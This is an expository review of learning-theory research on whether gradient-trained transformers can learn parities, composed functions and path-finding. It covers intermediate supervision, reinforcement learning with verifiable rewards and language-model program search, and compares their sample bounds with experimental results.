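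They also trained transformers on parities of 32 out of 64 bits, with 100,000 examples. A model trained only on the final label did no better than a constant prediction. A model trained with losses on the intermediate values, but without teacher forcing or the filter, learned some of the lower levels but never the parity itself. Adding either one was enough to solve the task.

Kim and Suzuki prove a lower bound for training on a finite data set without intermediate values, but it is weak at realistic sizes. In their proof, an adversary can choose the errors in the gradients. Ignoring constants, for d = 64 the bound guarantees that training needs more than about three steps only if there are 64¹² examples, which is more than the number of different 64-bit inputs. The experiment is better evidence of failure at this size.

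Written steps may also let a transformer compute functions that it otherwise could not. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) studies tasks in which a sequence of actions changes a state, such as shuffles that move an object among five positions. Complexity theorists believe that a transformer with a fixed number of layers cannot compute the final state of a long sequence directly, whatever its weights. If so, no training method could succeed without written steps. The paper proves that a one-layer transformer trained by GD learns to track the state when it uses written steps.

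The length of the sequences a trained model can solve depends on the actions. If exactly one action leads from any state to any other, as with the rotations of a dial, a model trained on short sequences also solves much longer ones. With shuffles, many actions move an object from one position to another, which makes it harder for attention to focus on the relevant action. The model then solves only sequences a constant factor longer than those in training. But it can train on its own solutions to these, and each round doubles the length it can solve.

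### Rewarding only the final answer

Correct intermediate steps are expensive to collect, so developers of language models often use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the model writes out many attempts and a program checks only the final answers. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (Barzilai, Wolf and Basri, 2026) analyzes a simplified version in which the model already has a fixed set of skills and picks one at each of S steps. Training reinforces the choices made in successful attempts.

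The outcome depends on each skill's task-advantage ratio at each step, which is the chance of a correct final answer when the model picks the skill divided by the chance when it does not. On average, training makes a skill more likely if its ratio is above 1 and less likely if it is below 1. Suppose that, throughout training, the right skill at every step has a ratio of at least 1 + α and all other ratios are below 1. Then the number of training rounds needed grows only like (1 + 1/α)S², apart from a logarithmic factor and a factor that depends on the starting probabilities and the desired accuracy.

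For parities, α is tiny. Suppose a model goes through d bits and decides at random whether to include each one. The right decision on one bit helps only when all the other decisions are right too, so it makes the chance of a correct answer ½ + 2⁻ᵈ instead of ½. This gives an α of 2^(−(d−1)), or about one in 537 million for d = 30. In a task where each wrong step reduces the chance of success by a fifth, using the right skill at any step multiplies that chance by 1/0.8 compared with a wrong step, so α is ¼ however long the chain is. Barzilai and colleagues think that most reasoning problems given to language models are closer to the second kind.

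Training on rewards can also lead a poor starting model to the wrong solution. In one example, the prompt is 1 or 2 with equal probability, and the model writes two digits. The checker always accepts two 1s, and it accepts two 2s only if the prompt is 1. If the model writes 1 with probability p each time, starting with 1 succeeds with probability p and starting with 2 succeeds with probability (1 − p)/2. Starting with 1 is more likely to succeed only if p is above ⅓. Below that, training converges to a model that always writes 2 and is right half the time.

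Training can also reveal part of a solution, which gives the model more information than a reward alone but less than a full solution. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (Amani, Lotfi and colleagues, 2025) tests this on a task called chain-of-parities. Given input bits X₁, …, X_L, the model writes pairs of bits Yᵢ, Zᵢ. It can choose Yᵢ freely, but Zᵢ must be the parity of Xᵢ, Yᵢ and the previous Z. With L = 16, a random answer is fully correct with probability 1 in 65,536.

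The method shows the model the beginning of a correct solution and rewards it for completing the rest. When the model does well on an example, it sees less of that solution next time, and when it does badly, it sees more. If only the last pair is missing, a random guess is right half the time, so rewards are frequent from the start.

Amani and colleagues used a language model with about a billion parameters and 1,024 solved examples. When they trained the model on the solutions and then applied ordinary reinforcement learning, its reward stayed at 0.1, which it gets for the right format alone. The model learned the task in under 700 rounds when they revealed partial solutions and adapted to its progress. An earlier method that reveals partial solutions without adapting reached a reward of only 0.8 after more than 16,000 rounds.

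The 1,024 solved examples contained more than enough information, since every Z is a parity of some of the 32 X and Y bits and Gaussian elimination would need only about 34 examples on average. Amani and colleagues attribute the failure of ordinary training to the number of examples SGD needs to learn a three-bit parity, which grows like L². But L² is only 256 for L = 16, ignoring constant factors, so the growth rate alone does not explain why 1,024 were too few. On school and competition mathematics, their method outperformed ordinary reinforcement learning when applied to base models, but it did not help models already tuned to follow instructions.

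### A path-finding task that transformers learn

The arguments about composed functions would also suggest that transformers fail on the task in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2026). The task uses a graph in which many separate paths of equal length start from one root. Given the last node of a path, the model has to name the first node after the root. A program would solve this by stepping backwards along the edges. In an earlier version by Gregor Bachmann and Vaishnavh Nagarajan, every input contained a new graph, and transformers trained to predict the next token failed even on small graphs.

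Noroozizadeh and colleagues instead used one fixed graph, which the model had to store in its weights. The model trained on every edge, in both directions, and on the correct first node for 75% of the paths. For the other paths, the last node and the first node never appeared together in training. If the model stored edges as a lookup table, it would have to learn to chain up to ten lookups, with no reward for getting only some of them right. Yet transformers reached up to 100% accuracy on the held-out paths, in graphs of up to 50,000 nodes. Mamba, a different sequence model, also succeeded.

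The model succeeds because training gives nodes on the same path similar embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each node inside the network. The model can then pick the neighbor of the root whose embedding is most like that of the last node, so one comparison replaces ten lookups. The embeddings become similar in this way even when the model trains only on single edges. When Noroozizadeh and colleagues froze the embeddings, so that only a lookup table was possible, models failed to learn the composition.

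Researchers don't yet know why gradient descent arrives at this arrangement. On small graphs, a lookup table forms within two training steps, while the useful embeddings take about 100 and are no more compact than the table. The evidence so far comes from artificial graphs and small and medium-sized models, so it is unclear how far it extends to facts stated in ordinary language.

This success does not contradict the lower bounds. Noroozizadeh and colleagues point out that a worst-case bound for a class shows only that some function in it is hard. A few results show that a particular function is hard, such as the full parity, but nobody has connected them to a graph stored in the weights.

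The training data also differ. The bound for k-fold composition applies to a learner trained only on complete compositions, whereas the model here is also trained on every edge. Because the paths never meet, the model only has to represent which nodes are on the same path, not the order of the steps between them. In k-fold composition, each input contains new visible permutations that change where every element ends up, so no fixed arrangement of embeddings could place each starting element near its result.

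## Short programs: trained networks against program search

A few lines of code can compute a parity or walk along the edges of a graph, so a learner could search among short programs instead of adjusting the weights of a network. *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs* (Singhal, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) compares these two ways of learning. ERM, or empirical risk minimization, means picking the hypothesis that makes the fewest errors on the training examples.

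### Why a short program needs few examples

Suppose the target is a program of L characters from an alphabet of A characters. There are at most Aᴸ programs of that length. One with a test error above ε labels all of m random examples correctly with probability below e^(−εm), so the chance that any such bad program fits the data is below Aᴸe^(−εm). If the learner tries programs in order of length and stops at the first one that fits, then with probability at least 1 − δ its test error is at most

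(L ln A + ln(2L²/δ))/m.

The second term is needed because L is not known in advance. The number of input bits does not appear, but it has a small indirect effect because naming a bit's position takes more characters when there are many bits.

A Python program for the parity of ten given positions takes about 100 characters, and the standard ASCII alphabet has 128. With δ = 10⁻¹⁰, the bound guarantees 94.7% accuracy from 10,000 examples and 99.5% from 100,000. With 1,000 examples it guarantees only 46.7%, which is worse than guessing, and with 200 it gives no guarantee. The bound requires this many examples because it covers every possible program. If the target is known to be a parity of ten out of 100 bits, about 50 examples are enough.

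The search takes most of the computation. There are about 10²¹ strings of ten characters and more than 10²¹⁰ strings of 100, so no computer could try them all.

### A language model as the source of candidates

Singhal and colleagues replace the enumeration with a pretrained language model. They give the model 100 labeled examples and ask for a concise Python function that is not a trainable model. The prompt does not mention parities or any other type of rule. The model proposes up to five programs. The researchers run each one on another 100 examples, keep the one with the fewest errors, and measure its accuracy on a further 10,000. The language model's weights do not change.

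The paper proves a guarantee for this procedure, but the guarantee assumes that the language model is already good at most of the hard part, finding a good program. For five proposals and 95% confidence, the theorem requires each proposal to have at least a 52% chance of a test error of at most ε. Even then, the chosen program's error can be as high as ε plus 35 percentage points. If a program makes no mistakes on the 100 selection examples, a simpler calculation shows with 95% confidence that its test error is below 5%, which is a tighter bound.

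Singhal and colleagues tested this on 13 tasks with inputs of 100 bits or digits, using OpenAI's GPT-5-Thinking, which could write and run code while working on its answer. For comparison, they trained a transformer with about 1.4 billion parameters from scratch on 200 examples, and fine-tuned (continued training on the task) pretrained models of similar size. The table gives test accuracy in percent.

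| Task | Trained from scratch | Fine-tuned | Program search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity of all 100 bits | 49.3 | 50.4 | 100 |
| Parity of the first 50 bits | 50.6 | 51.3 | 100 |
| Parity of 3 unknown bits | 49.7 | 51.0 | 100 |
| Parity of 10 unknown bits | 50.3 | 50.5 | 100 |
| Parity after one step of a cellular automaton | 49.4 | 50.7 | 100 |
| Contains 10101010 | 51.5 | 61.5 | 100 |
| Contains 00111111 | 53.6 | 57.6 | 100 |
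| Is a palindrome | 49.2 | 49.6 | 100 |
| Balanced brackets of two kinds | 51.4 | 52.7 | 100 |
| Is a prime number | 58.8 | 57.2 | 100 |
| Is prime after adding 47 | 53.6 | 58.7 | 80.6 |
| Cycle counting | 53.5 | 65.7 | 96.9 |
| Parity of the SHA-256 hash | 49.8 | 50.8 | 50.1 |

The networks trained from scratch memorized the training set, labeling all 200 examples correctly. Varying the learning rate between 0.0000008 and 8 and the batch size between 10 and 200 made no difference on the ten-bit parity. For fine-tuning, Singhal and colleagues chose the settings with the best test accuracy, which favors the networks.

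A network's accuracy on primality can overstate what it has learned. When the composite numbers could end in any digit, the network trained from scratch reached 90%, but a rule that uses only the last digit gets about 80%. When all composites ended in 1, 3, 7 or 9, as most primes do, the network's accuracy fell to the 59% in the table.

The programs also worked on other input lengths. When all the examples had ten bits, the search found programs for the three-bit parity and for pattern matching that were still perfectly accurate on 100-bit inputs. The trained networks' accuracy fell to chance on longer inputs.

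### How much of the failure belongs to gradient descent

Two hundred examples are too few for gradient training to learn these parities, by any known estimate. Ignoring constants, the best proven rate for sparse parities of k bits out of n is n^(k−1) examples, which is 10,000 for three bits out of 100 and 10¹⁸ for ten. XGBoost, which uses decision trees rather than a neural network, also did no better than chance on every parity task. The experiment therefore shows that several standard methods fail on so little data, but it doesn't show a weakness specific to gradient descent.

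Singhal and colleagues also trained a smaller transformer, with about 75 million parameters, on up to 100,000 examples of three tasks. With 100,000 examples, it made 1,000 passes through the data, or about 390,000 steps. On the ten-bit parity, it labeled 99.8% of the training examples correctly but only 50.7% of new ones. The short-program bound guarantees 99.5% on new examples for a learner that could carry out the enumeration. The transformer's accuracy on new examples was 50.4% for the cellular automaton and 59.9% for primes.

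These runs are better evidence than the ones with 200 examples, but they used one learning rate and repeated a fixed set of examples. The same transformer reached only 53.9% on the ten-bit parity with 20-bit inputs. Jiang and colleagues' two-layer networks learned 20-bit parities even from noisy labels, using fresh examples throughout, so the training setup must explain part of the transformer's failure at 20 bits. The three-bit parity would have been a more informative test with 100,000 examples, which is ten times the number gradient training is estimated to need, but it was not among the three tasks.

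### A lower bound for low-precision SGD

The paper also proves that SGD needs many examples to learn parities of k out of n bits when each example reveals little. In each step, SGD draws a fresh batch and updates a single weight. It computes the derivative of the loss with respect to that weight on every example, rounds each value to b bits, and averages the results. If this procedure gets the test error down to 25% for every target, with probability at least 5/6, the total number of examples must be at least on the order of

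√N/2ᵇ,

where N is the number of candidate subsets. The proof turns SGD into a statistical query (SQ) algorithm:

1. Let q be the number of examples and t = q·2ᵇ. An example that yields only b bits has 2ᵇ possible outcomes. By a known conversion, about t statistical queries can replace all q examples, if each answer is as accurate as an average over about t examples.
2. One more query checks the result. It asks how often the learned hypothesis agrees with the label. The answer is at least ¾ if the labels come from a parity that SGD has learned, and ½ if they are coin flips.
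3. Parities are uncorrelated, so a query of this accuracy can distinguish only about t of the N candidates from coin flips. Covering all of them takes about N/t queries.
4. The procedure therefore needs t to be at least about N/t, which means that q·2ᵇ is at least about √N.

Unlike the SQ bounds for large batches, this one also holds for batches of a single example, but it is weak at the sizes in the experiment. For ten out of 100 bits, √N is about 4.2 million. Ignoring constants, the bound is then about 16,000 examples with 8-bit derivatives. With 16-bit derivatives, the precision at which Singhal and colleagues trained their networks, it is about 63, not much more than the 44 that any learner needs.

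Ordinary training also gets one derivative per weight from each example, not one in total. Two 16-bit derivatives already take up 32 bits, and at b = 32 the bound is less than one example. The bound also assumes that every example is new, but the experiment reused each example hundreds of times. The theorem therefore doesn't explain the failures in the experiment. The known sample sizes for gradient training on sparse parities are a more likely reason.

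### What the programs computed

Records in the paper's appendix show that GPT-5-Thinking treated the ten-bit parity examples as a system of linear equations modulo 2, which Gaussian elimination can solve. On primality, it tried rules based on digits and digit sums, then remainders after division by small numbers, and finally the Miller–Rabin test, a standard algorithm for recognizing primes. For the cellular automaton, it first looked for a linear rule and then tried nonlinear features, such as whether a certain pair of neighboring bits occurs an odd or even number of times. In the first version of the paper, these records come from the ChatGPT website, and the ones for primality and the ten-bit parity use inputs of length 50. They therefore illustrate the method but do not document the scored runs.

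Elimination alone doesn't quite solve the ten-bit task at length 100, because 100 equations in 100 unknowns often have two or four solutions instead of one. The wrong solutions typically involve about 50 positions, so preferring short programs identifies the right subset, and the selection examples can confirm it.

The search also found this parity from 100 examples in total, with 50 in the prompt. Elimination then leaves about 2⁵⁰ possible subsets, so finding the one with ten positions requires another method. One possible method, which an ordinary computer can run, is to list all 75 million sets of five positions and look for two whose parities combine to give the labels.

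The comparisons with Gaussian elimination assumed that the target was known to be a parity, but here the language model had to work that out. A person who knows the class can run elimination in a fraction of a second without a language model, so the model's main contribution on this task is to recognize which algorithm fits the data.

Recognition probably explains much of the success on the other tasks too. Only the parities of three and ten unknown bits require choosing among many thousands of candidates. Palindromes, balanced brackets and primes are textbook functions, and a language model has seen code for them many times. Adding 47 before testing for primality makes the function less familiar, and accuracy drops to 80.6%. In the first version of the paper, the cellular automaton at length 100 took 27 attempts instead of five.

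Singhal and colleagues tested program search on five public data sets, on subjects such as income, mushrooms and diabetes. They rescaled and shifted every input at random so that the language model would not recognize the data. With 100 examples for the prompt and 100 for selection, program search came within two percentage points of the best competing method on each data set. It therefore has some use beyond textbook functions, though it had no clear advantage on these data sets.

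The SHA-256 task differs from the cryptographic examples, although it also looks like a case of computational hardness. SHA-256 is a public function that scrambles its input into 256 bits, and the label is the parity of those bits. Python's standard library includes it, so the target fits in one line of code, and 100 selection examples would easily confirm a correct guess. Every method failed because the examples contain no clue that the labels come from SHA-256. A decryption function with a secret key is harder to learn, because even a learner who knows the encryption scheme still has to find the key.

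### Gradient-trained models that call other algorithms

GPT-5-Thinking was trained by gradient descent, yet it solved a task on which gradient training fails. This does not contradict the lower bounds, which limit what training can extract from gradients on examples of the target. GPT-5-Thinking received these examples after its training had finished, as text in a prompt. It could copy them exactly into a program, so the equations were never averaged together.

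The arrangement resembles the universal networks of Abbe and Sandon, who wrote elimination into the initial weights by hand. GPT-5-Thinking most likely learned about elimination from the many descriptions in its training text. The experiment therefore provides no evidence that gradient descent can discover elimination from inputs and labels. The count of 200 examples also excludes the vast amount of text the language model learned from beforehand.

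Singhal and colleagues put 200 examples in the prompts of language models with about 30 billion parameters and asked directly for the label of a new input. Accuracy on the parity tasks was between 50% and 54%, which is consistent with guessing, given that each score came from 100 test inputs. Even when a model could use tools, asking it for labels worked much worse than asking it for a program.

A system's results depend on what it has to produce, even when the underlying model stays the same. Two automated machine-learning systems, MLAgentBench and AIDE-ML, ran on GPT-5-Thinking with tools but searched for trained predictors instead of explicit rules. AIDE-ML scored between about 49% and 55.5% on every task.

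Proposing programs without running code worked only occasionally. Among open-weight models, OLMo-3-32B reached 83.5% on one pattern task and Qwen3-30B reached 80.4% on balanced brackets, but most other scores were near chance. These models date from 2025 and are smaller than the leading ones, so the results do not separate the effect of tools from that of model ability. Newer models may need less help.

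A system that calls an algorithm has that algorithm's limits. All the labels in these experiments were correct. If a constant fraction were wrong, the language model would have to produce an efficient algorithm that nobody has published to learn parities of many bits on long inputs.
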